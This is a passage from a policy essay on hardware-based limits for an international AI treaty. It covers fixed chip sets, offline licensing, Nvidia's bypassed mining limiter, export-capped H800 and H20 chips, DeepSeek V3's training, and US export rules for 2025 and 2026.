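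They present the calculation as an illustration and do not recommend a final number. Under the limit, loading the model onto a set would take about 75 days, so they suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The sets could exchange gradients during each opening, but nearly 300 times less often than in their example of a low-communication training run. The limit might also restrict the sets to text, because images and video need far more bandwidth, and armed forces that want to analyse drone footage would object.

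Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could have such a system within two years, using modified networking equipment, visits and cameras, without seeing any code. They acknowledge that a government leaving the agreement could easily undo the system by reconnecting the chips, and add that inspectors would have to be sure nobody had hidden a second communication device in the hall.

This limit is 25,000 times lower than the 25 gigabits a second in the MIRI draft because the two figures have different purposes. The draft's figure helps decide which chips count together and would not prevent them from training a model. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, a 25-gigabit link would carry the gradients in about 90 seconds per step, or three and a half months over 100,000 steps. A government could tolerate that delay. A treaty that exempted capped hardware would need a limit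 much closer to one megabit a second.

The size of the fixed set is also a problem. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips because that is a reasonable size for running a large model efficiently. On the draft's assumptions, though, 128 H100s with no outside connection would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and 10^25 in two and a half years. Sets of 128 might therefore be acceptable under a treaty that banned only frontier-scale runs, but MIRI's lower threshold requires sets of closer to 16 chips.

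The draft would count even a hall of 16-chip sets with one-megabit links as a covered cluster, since the chips are in the same place. This rule is sensible because someone could cable neighbouring sets together in an afternoon. To exempt the hall, negotiators would have to waive the rule for capped hardware and rely on inspectors, seals or cameras to keep the sets unconnected.

One option that Wasil and colleagues list is to make slow links a standalone treaty obligation. A fast cable would then be a violation whatever the chips were running, and inspectors would not need activity logs to detect it. That would suit a secret site better than Article VII, which uses the same restriction to help inspectors judge the workload.

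### Would special treatment be unfair?

Scher and colleagues themselves raise the objection that paragraph 5 might weaken the agreement if parties see different checks for different sites as unfair. They do not answer it separately, but the surrounding commentary offers a partial reply. Every covered cluster has to pass verification, and only the methods vary, not always because of secrecy. For example, a large data centre that once trained frontier models might be monitored more closely than other sites because it could contribute most to a prohibited run.

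Commercial operators might accept this, but governments outside the Executive Council have more reason to object. The United States and China could each veto the Technical Body's decisions, presumably including any that imposed a demanding inspection protocol on their own bases. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. A state without a seat would have neither protection, and its defence ministry would be negotiating with an inspectorate that answers to two foreign powers.

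An outright exemption for armed forces would make the complaint stronger, because it would remove a verification duty that all parties share. A capability cap could avoid this, since the treaty need not mention armed forces. The treaty could exempt any operator from workload inspection if its hardware cannot exceed the training threshold. A bank or a hospital could then claim the same treatment as an intelligence agency, and all three would accept less capable computers in exchange for privacy. The 16-chip limit already works this way. States with many classified computers would still benefit most, and their rivals would have to tolerate thousands of accelerators running models unknown to them.

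## Chips that limit their own networking or operations: the RAND designs

The MIRI draft's limit on clusters depends on inspectors or cameras to make sure that nobody joins two together. A chip could instead enforce the limit itself. In October 2023, when the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips, it asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large models. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the department offered to consider exempting chips with such limits from the controls. A defence ministry would similarly accept less capable hardware in exchange for less scrutiny.

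Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The fixed set caps bandwidth and cluster size together, and offline licensing puts a quota on a chip's operations.

### How a fixed set works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) describes chips that each carry an authorisation to connect only with others in an assigned set. Someone, probably the manufacturer, decides which chips belong to the set. A protected circuit called a root of trust authenticates each chip's identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts it up. Before two chips exchange data at full speed, each confirms that the other belongs to the set. Communication with anything outside the set is severely limited. The chips also check for changes, such as altered firmware or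 an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they find one.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and may connect to any authorised partners up to a maximum number, which only a regulator or another trusted body can change. The chips check this maximum periodically and cut connections if it has fallen. CNAS likewise favours limits that the exporter can update as developers change how they train models.

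It is unclear which part of a cluster should enforce the limit. Management software already shows how chips are connected, but the operator controls that software and could use it to cheat. A single chip or network card can detect only its immediate neighbours, so it cannot measure the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can read each other's data. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but a later chip would probably need similar circuits on the fast ports between accelerators.

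*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such protocol. The operator first lists, by device number, every pair of chips that may communicate. The chips use public-key cryptography to authorise the connection, then switch to a faster method for the data. Each sending chip has a single key for all its partners, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips at once. In one variant, a security processor must get permission from an outside authority to send data, and the authority can limit the bandwidth or time. A ministry would presumably want to fix the list once, at the factory, and have no further contact with the authority.

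### What one set could train

Suppose a treaty allowed fixed sets of 256 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, one set performs 256 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 10^17, operations a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 114 days, 10^25 in just over three years and 10^26 in about 31 years. Such a set is far too large for the MIRI draft, which prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. It looks much safer under a treaty that bans only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, because 31 years is too long to spend training a model.

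The 31-year figure assumes that a set works alone. Thirty-two sets that could share a run without losing efficiency would finish it in about a year, and low-communication training is an attempt to do this over slow links. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator who compromised a few devices could also use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients between sets. Altering one chip in each of the 32 sets would mean tampering with 32 of the 8,192 chips. The altered chips might be too slow to carry all the traffic, but this is still a weakness that licensing doesn't have, because a cheat would need to defeat the licence on every chip in the run.

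Repairs are also a problem, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a set designed to reject new chips cannot easily accept a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question. A ministry could order each set with authorised spares, but a spare is also a working accelerator, so inspectors would have to count it towards the size of the set.

### How a licence works

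For offline licensing, the most detailed plan is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips through an update. It works as follows:

1. A regulator writes a small file that contains the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance. The regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key.
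2. When the chip starts up, or when its previous allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its memory. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot forge one. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
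4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it will do no more work until it finds one.

The system is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. If a computer had no link to outside networks, its operator could email a list of device numbers to the regulator from another machine and carry the licences back into the building. The regulator would learn how many chips there were, but not what they were computing.

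Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. All AI chips can count them, and a chip could compare its several clocks to detect tampering. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last six to seven days. In that time, 10,000 H100s with one such licence each could still perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

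In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, because preserving the balance would require memory that the owner could not rewrite. This would annoy a military operator, since a base with an unreliable generator would use up licences quickly.

The chip also needs a permanent record of the licences it has used. Petrie suggests storing this in eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can change only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If a chip had 100 spare eFuses and each licence used one, licences would need to last at least 18 days on average to cover five years of use. Longer licences give the regulator less control. In 18 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the MIRI limit.

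### Why a quota cannot separate inference from training

Inference uses up a quota just as training does, so a larger pool of chips running inference needs a quota that also permits a larger training run. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running all year at 40% of peak perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. A quota that let a ministry use its models on these chips around the clock would therefore also permit a training run more than 100 times the MIRI limit.

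The regulator could run this pool for about 292 days a year and stay below 10^26 FLOP. Staying below 10^25 would limit it to 29 days a year, and staying below 10^24 to less than three.

Even these limits would only delay a large training run, because developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later. A pool restricted to just under 10^26 FLOP a year could complete a run of nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP over two years. A lifetime allowance would prevent this, but 10,000 chips with a joint lifetime allowance of 10^26 FLOP would use it up within ten months. A quota would be less of a burden for a state with fewer chips, but that state would also be less likely to finish a large run without a quota.

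Other meters might separate the two kinds of work better. Kulp and colleagues list energy, uptime, multiplications, traffic to memory and traffic between chips, among others. In a table adapted from theirs, O'Gara and colleagues associate traffic between chips with both distributed training and distributed inference. But only training needs to move much data between sets, so a quota on the data leaving a set would be more useful than a quota on operations. That design would again be a fixed set, with a meter in place of a slow link.

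Licensing is more useful for keeping track of chips. A stolen or smuggled accelerator soon stops working, because nobody can apply for its next licence without lying to the regulator. If an inspector finds that chips are missing from a site, the regulator can stop licensing them. This would help stop a ministry moving accelerators from its exempted pool to a secret hall, but it would not help against a ministry that trained a prohibited model in the declared hall.

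### Firmware, fuses and missing circuits

A cap on a chip can take one of three forms, which differ in how hard the limit is to remove and whether anyone can change it after the sale.

| Form of the limit | What it takes to remove | Can the regulator tighten it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Different software, or a flaw in the existing software | Yes, with an update |
| Fuses | Physical changes to each chip, if no software can override the fuses | Only if the manufacturer left some fuses unused |
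| Missing circuits | A different chip | No |

Firmware is the quickest way to add these limits. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could have a proof of concept in three months and deploy a licensing system within a year, while a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years. He thought the H100 already had the most important protections, since it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware and can block a return to an older version. But the manufacturer's signature is a single point of failure. If the company signs a flawed version, every chip that still accepts that version is open to the same attack, and if someone steals the signing key, every chip is vulnerable.

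The chip's meters are not ready either. The H100 already counts its operations and the data passing over its links, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters the weakest basis for a meter that must resist an adversary. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari still rates on-chip metering as needing research and cites one forecast of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have it.

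Fuses are harder to undo because burning them physically changes the chip. A manufacturer could burn the membership of a fixed set into the fuses before delivery. If the circuits that enforce the limit read only the fuses, no later software could add a member. The manufacturer would have to make sure the circuits work this way, because if firmware enforces the limit based on the fuses, the limit is no more secure than the firmware.

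Petrie has also proposed enforcing licences in hardware. As Ansari describes it, a chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each able to cut off an essential circuit without a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip, although the blocks would lie exposed across its surface.

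An attacker cannot switch on a circuit that the chip doesn't have. Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining cards, for example, have no display outputs, and no update can add them. An equivalent accelerator would have no fast ports, or only enough to reach the other chips in its set. The operator might still find another path. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips can pass data through the server's main processor when the direct links are closed, although this is slower. The manufacturer would therefore have to limit every port, including those the chip needs for ordinary work.

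### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter, 2021–2022

Nvidia in effect ran a small-scale public test of a capability cap intended to hinder one use of a chip and leave another alone. The cap was in firmware and drivers, the software through which a computer controls a graphics card. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards that the company had designed for video games. On 18 February 2021, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the forthcoming RTX 3060 would recognise the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and perform them at about half speed, while running games normally.

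Nvidia had described a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware). The limit first failed in March 2021, when the company itself published a driver for developers that removed it in some configurations. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that from mid-May the company shipped new cards with a revised limiter that would not accept the old driver. The change did not affect cards already sold.

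Outsiders defeated the revised limiter about a year later. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash, a mining software company, announced on 7 May 2022 that it could restore full speed on some cards. Several news outlets tested and confirmed the claim, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. One card went from about 80 million hashes (the guesses that miners compete to make) a second to more than 110 million. Later that month, NiceHash announced that it had also recovered 90% of the speed of two newer models, which had another version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported the company's claim that every card in the series was now fully or 90% unlocked.

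The comparison is not quite fair to Petrie's design. A licence meter only has to count, which Petrie considers simpler than recognising one kind of calculation among many, as Nvidia's limiter had to do. Miners also had no reason to hide what they were doing, whereas a ministry that had signed a treaty would at least have to keep its tampering secret from inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues draw this distinction between attackers who fear discovery and those who do not.

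In other ways, the miners tested the limiter less severely than a government would. People defeated it even though, by May 2022, a buyer needed close to a year of mining to recover the price of most cards. A government that wanted a frontier model would have more money, more time and better laboratories, and it would not have to publish its method. The limiter lasted about 15 months, and its maker accidentally broke it in the first few weeks, so a treaty meant to last for decades could hardly rely on a limiter like this one.

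*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports firmware features to make smuggled chips less useful, but concedes that they are "not intended to achieve perfect security". That standard is reasonable against smuggling, where disabling most of the chips counts as a success. In an exempted defence pool, however, one owner keeps all the chips together, so someone who finds an exploitable flaw in one can probably exploit it in all of them.

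### The March 2026 draft rule

Washington nevertheless considered relying on software to stop chips from being linked together. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on AI chip exports. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a document seen by Reuters. Under the proposal, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. An exemption would require the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to use software that prevented anyone from linking them to other chips to form a cluster.

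The software condition would have mattered because 1,000 chips are already a substantial cluster. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* gives the threshold in terms of Nvidia's GB300, which is much faster than the H100. Even 1,000 H100s, working as one machine at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. The draft thus treated chips as less dangerous if they could not join a cluster, which is the principle behind a fixed set.

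It would have been a weak version of the principle, suited to buyers the United States broadly trusts. Software on the buyer's machines is easier to change than a fuse, and the exporter's monitoring was presumably meant to make up for that. A defence ministry would probably accept the software more readily than the monitoring.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after notice of its review appeared. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, quotes an official as saying the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". The government gave no reason on its website, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). So the exemption never took effect, and no exporter had to show that such software worked.

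### A switch over wartime systems

Armed forces can object to a licensed chip because whoever signs the licences can stop it from working. Petrie presents this as an advantage, since a regulator who learned of a very dangerous capability could delay licences for many chips at once. But an outside body could also shut down a defence ministry's intelligence analysis during a war by not renewing the chips' licences.

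The quota's effect depends largely on who must sign the licenses. Petrie suggests that a chip might require signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If the United States and China could each license their own military chips alone, the quota would not constrain either country. Requiring both countries' signatures would let each disable the other's chips by refusing to sign. An international body would be less threatening than a rival, but under the MIRI draft either country could veto that body's decisions.

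A ministry could protect itself by keeping a reserve of licences. Petrie counts such stockpiling as an attack on the system, and wants the regulator to issue a chip new licences only after proof that it has used its old ones. A year's reserve for 10,000 H100s is enough for a training run of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ministry with enough licences for a long war could also use them to break the treaty.

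Chipmakers have objected too. In August 2025 Nvidia said publicly that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any, because they would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, possibly including regular location checks. Location checks fall well short of remote shutdown, but a chip that reports its location to a foreign server would still be unacceptable on most secret networks.

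CNAS has tried to answer the fear of back doors. It condemns the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device designed to let officials read private data, and argues that good designs need no such access. An earlier CNAS report (2024) says that operating licences also require no secret monitoring. This is a good answer to the fear of spying, but it does little for a commander who worries about shutdown, because an openly declared licence still expires.

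A permanent limit is the better reply. If the manufacturer fixes which chips belong to a set before delivery, the chips need no outside messages, and nobody can turn them off remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar distinction between agreements based on a ruleset and enforcement at someone's discretion. A ministry can study a fixed rule before buying the hardware, but it cannot know how a foreign official will use discretion in a crisis. The adjustable cap depends on such discretion, because a regulator who can lower the number of partners can break up a working cluster.

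Even with a permanent limit, chips that shut themselves down when they detect a change could fail when the military needs them, because a fault or an enemy could trigger the shutdown. Defense ministries would probably prefer chips that keep running and preserve evidence of tampering for the next inspection.

The larger drawback is that nobody can tighten a permanent limit. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation a model needs to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. The 256-chip set could then train it in under five months instead of 31 years. Negotiators could choose much smaller sets at the start, though that would hamper inference somewhat, or lower the limit with each new generation of hardware, which would work only if ministries gave up their old chips.

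## Export-limited chips: the A800, H800 and H20, and what was trained on them

The Commerce Department's March 2026 draft would have relied on software to keep buyers from linking chips. Nvidia had already limited the hardware itself to stay below the thresholds in the department's earlier export rules. From late 2022 it sold Chinese customers accelerators with slower links, and later one with slower arithmetic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one of the strongest models of 2024 on 2,048 of these chips. This is the largest public trial of capped accelerators so far, though the buyers had never promised not to train on them.

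### The 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its inputs and outputs had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions but excluding traffic with its own memory, and its speed had to reach 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, would refuse most licence applications by default.

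Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and direct links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second, only just met both conditions. The rule covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering either one, and it lowered the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, and its arithmetic speed was still more than three times the threshold.

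The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links, so a chip would still need a licence if its owner could restore the full speed by changing the firmware. A treaty could borrow that wording to exclude this weakest kind of cap. But it would need a better way to determine a chip's specifications, because the bureau took the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

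### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year later the bureau dropped the condition on links. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training. The new rule controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could sell small, fast chips that were each below the speed threshold, and the buyer could combine many of them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the resulting lower-tier thresholds as a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

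Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, again fell just below the export limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The table gives Nvidia's figures for the server version of each chip, including the H200, an improved H100 that became important later.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Direct links between chips (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
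| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has faster memory and the same links between chips, which suits it to inference. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves few users at once, it spends most of its time waiting for this data. An H20 can therefore generate text for one user up to a fifth faster than an H100, though it is much slower for training.

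That comes close to what treaty drafters would want from a capped chip. But the H20's full-speed links make it easy to connect many of them into a large cluster, and the 2023 rule did not limit how many a customer could buy.

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip. The main stage took 2.664 million of these, or 54 days on the whole cluster. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

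Part of the saving came from the model's design rather than the chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's paper on its hardware (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), estimates that each token needed about a tenth of the computation that Llama 3.1 405B would have required.

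The drawback of this design is heavy data traffic between chips. Each of these layers has 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Every token went to eight of these experts, plus one that processes all tokens, and the results then had to be sent back. Exchanging data took about as long as computing, so doing one after the other instead of both at once would have made the run take roughly twice as long.

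DeepSeek's engineers reduced this traffic or hid it in several ways:

- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crossed the network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server passed it on to the right chips. A token whose experts sat in all eight servers would have needed twice as much network traffic.
- They overlapped transfers with computation. Each chip handled two batches in opposite phases, so that it computed on one while data for the other was in transit. This hid nearly all of the traffic between experts.
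- They did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which can double its speed, and sent tokens to the experts in 8 bits, which halved the data. The results still came back in 16 bits.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits the calculations of a single layer across several chips. Those chips have to exchange results constantly, and Zhao and colleagues considered the H800's slower links too inefficient for that. The engineers had to save a lot of memory elsewhere to do without it.

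The 8-bit arithmetic is also relevant to precision caps, because DeepSeek used software to work around a limit on the H800's precision. DeepSeek found that the chip kept only about 14 bits when it added up 8-bit products, which produced errors of almost 2% in one test. Its engineers moved the partial sums to more precise circuits on the chip after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The limit would have been harder to work around on a chip without those more precise circuits.

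### What the cap cost and what it failed to stop

It is hard to say how much the slower links slowed DeepSeek's training, because nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800 handled communication during training. If all 20 had been free for arithmetic, and the run had sped up in proportion, the main stage would have taken about 46 days instead of 54. That eight-day saving is probably an upper limit, since an H100 would also have used some of its blocks for network traffic.

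Zhao and colleagues measured the cluster at 39% to 44% of its 16-bit peak speed, depending on how one counts the operations. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the true efficiency was lower. The reported figure looks ordinary for a large run on uncapped chips, but I would not read much into that comparison either way.

DeepSeek probably lost more engineers' time than chip time to the cap. Nvidia slowed the links inside each server, but they were still about four times as fast as the links between servers. There, each chip had its own network card running at 50 gigabytes a second, which the export rule did not limit. One card carried 400,000 times the one megabit a second that Scher and Thiergart used in their example for a whole set of 128 chips. Because the H800 never had a tight cap between servers, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against imposing one.

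The number of chips seems to have mattered more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory support 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They do not name the policies, but American export controls are the obvious candidate. At the same efficiency, 16,384 H800s could have finished V3's main stage in a week, or performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 54 days.

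Slow links can also slow inference, especially for a mixture of experts, whose tokens must travel between chips at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3, spread over many chips with links of 50 gigabytes per second, could in theory generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links of a newer Nvidia system, which joins 72 chips, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. For an analyst reading a summary, 67 tokens a second is plenty, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so the lower rate would delay its answer. This is a reason to prefer fixed sets of chips with full-speed links inside them to a cap like the H800's, which slowed the links inside each server.

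A ministry with modest needs could manage with much less. Training V3 took 2,048 accelerators, but Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete model for a single user at nearly 20 tokens a second, on a server that has a consumer graphics card and costs around $10,000.

### Recovering performance inside the rules

Nvidia adapted existing designs to fit the thresholds, but a company that designed a chip for them from the start could get better performance. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched possible designs that comply with limits on TPP, bandwidth and performance density, and estimated how fast each would run a language model. The best designs were an estimated 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill, when the model processes the user's text, and 27% faster at decoding, when it generates the answer.

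The difference makes sense because prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, which the rules limit directly, while decoding depends mostly on memory. The 27% is good news for a treaty that permits inference, since designers could give armed forces a better chip without raising its arithmetic speed. Ning and Wentzlaff did not study training, so their results do not show how much training performance a designer could recover.

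They also argue that regulators should limit a chip's architecture as well as its theoretical speed, because chips with the same theoretical speed can perform very differently on real work. Combining the two kinds of limit narrowed this spread in performance by a factor of up to 42, which would let a regulator predict more accurately what a chip can do. As an example, they describe rules that would produce gaming chips with inherently poor AI performance.

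But fast decoding is also useful for training. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these answers a critical bottleneck. A chip like the H20 would handle this step well, so the line between inference and training chips is less clear than it was in 2022.

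### A threshold on four measurements

The H800 had reduced interconnect speed but kept its arithmetic speed, while the reverse was true of the H20. A rule that limits several properties together leaves less room for such trade-offs. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), proposed such a rule to the Commerce Secretary. It would use four parameters that he called observable and auditable: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

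Each year the intelligence agencies would assess the best chip China could make in commercially relevant numbers, and American companies could sell chips only marginally better than that. A treaty could copy the four parameters but not the method of setting them, because Moolenaar's limit rises as Chinese chips improve, while a limit meant to prevent training would have to fall as algorithms improve.

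Moolenaar also worried about "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and wanted to hold China's total computing capacity to 10% of America's. That might preserve an American lead, but it would not prevent a large training run. He said US companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025. A tenth of that is 1.4 million, nearly 700 times the number that trained V3, though many of them are presumably slower than an H800.

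### From chips to sites: the rules in 2025 and 2026

The US government has since tightened its controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China required a licence, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December it approved exports of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China (Mondaq, 2026), chiefly the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Committees in Congress have responded with bills that would write export controls on advanced chips into law.

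At the same time, the bureau began to count total computing capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave most countries outside a group of close allies a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A separate exemption let a single recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The government never enforced the rule.

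Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in third countries, particularly in Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the bureau released an interim rule to restrict this, to take effect on publication, then scheduled for 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA (2026) equates 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to chips already installed if their use changes.

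At 40% of peak speed, a site with 12 million TPP would complete the computation for V3 in just over four months and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months. It would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's agreement in 39 days, so the threshold is too high for an agreement like that.

The bureau adds up capacity across linked data centres, because splitting it between sites would otherwise be an easy way around the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites with digital links that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. To apply that definition, an inspector would have to know a good deal about what the sites were doing. The MIRI draft's threshold of 25 gigabits a second is cruder, but an inspector can check it by looking at the equipment.

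The 12 million TPP limit applies to the computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies without a licence. The data centre may hold far more, so the limit is also not a capability cap. The rule depends partly on the workload, because it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules. Enforcement now relies on data centres to identify their customers and keep records, which an intelligence agency could hardly do for a foreign inspector.

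### If the buyer had accepted the cap

DeepSeek broke no promise by training on H800s, which it bought legally and used as well as it could. A state that had accepted capped chips by treaty would also have agreed not to train a frontier model, so using DeepSeek's methods to train one would violate the agreement. The engineers would know this, and one of them might report it. But inspectors who could not see the workload would not see the methods, because they are software.

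Treaty inspectors could see the network, which an export regulator seldom can once a chip has left the country. Leaving smuggled chips aside, the bureau's 2022 rule limited which chips Nvidia could sell, but not how DeepSeek connected them. An inspector in DeepSeek's data hall would find eight fast network cards in every server, and could object to them without asking what the chips were computing. The treaty could therefore cap network speed between servers.

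A treaty would also change the supplier's incentives. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so it built chips just below each threshold, but it had little reason to lie about their specifications because Washington could punish it. Under a treaty, American and Chinese companies might each supply their own armed forces. Inspectors would then have to test the chips, because they could not rely on specifications from a manufacturer whose own government was under inspection.

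A treaty limit would be harder to revise than the US export thresholds, because the states it restricts would have to consent. The United States changed its thresholds after a year without asking the buyers, but even that was too late to affect V3. The new rule ended H800 sales but did not require buyers to return chips already delivered, so DeepSeek could still use its H800s for V3, which it published more than a year later, in December 2024. A treaty could require the chips' return, if negotiators included this before the ministries took delivery.

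## Training across slow links: how much a bandwidth cap prevents

DeepSeek's training run did not test a tight cap on the links between servers. But other developers have trained models over ordinary internet connections, using methods that let groups of chips exchange hundreds or thousands of times less data. These methods make it harder to set a bandwidth cap that stops training but still lets a ministry use its models.

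### Averaging after many steps

In ordinary data-parallel training, groups of chips average their gradients at every step, so their copies of the model stay identical. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the copies diverge for a while. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, set out one round roughly as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ.
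2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Group m ends the round with parameters θₘ.
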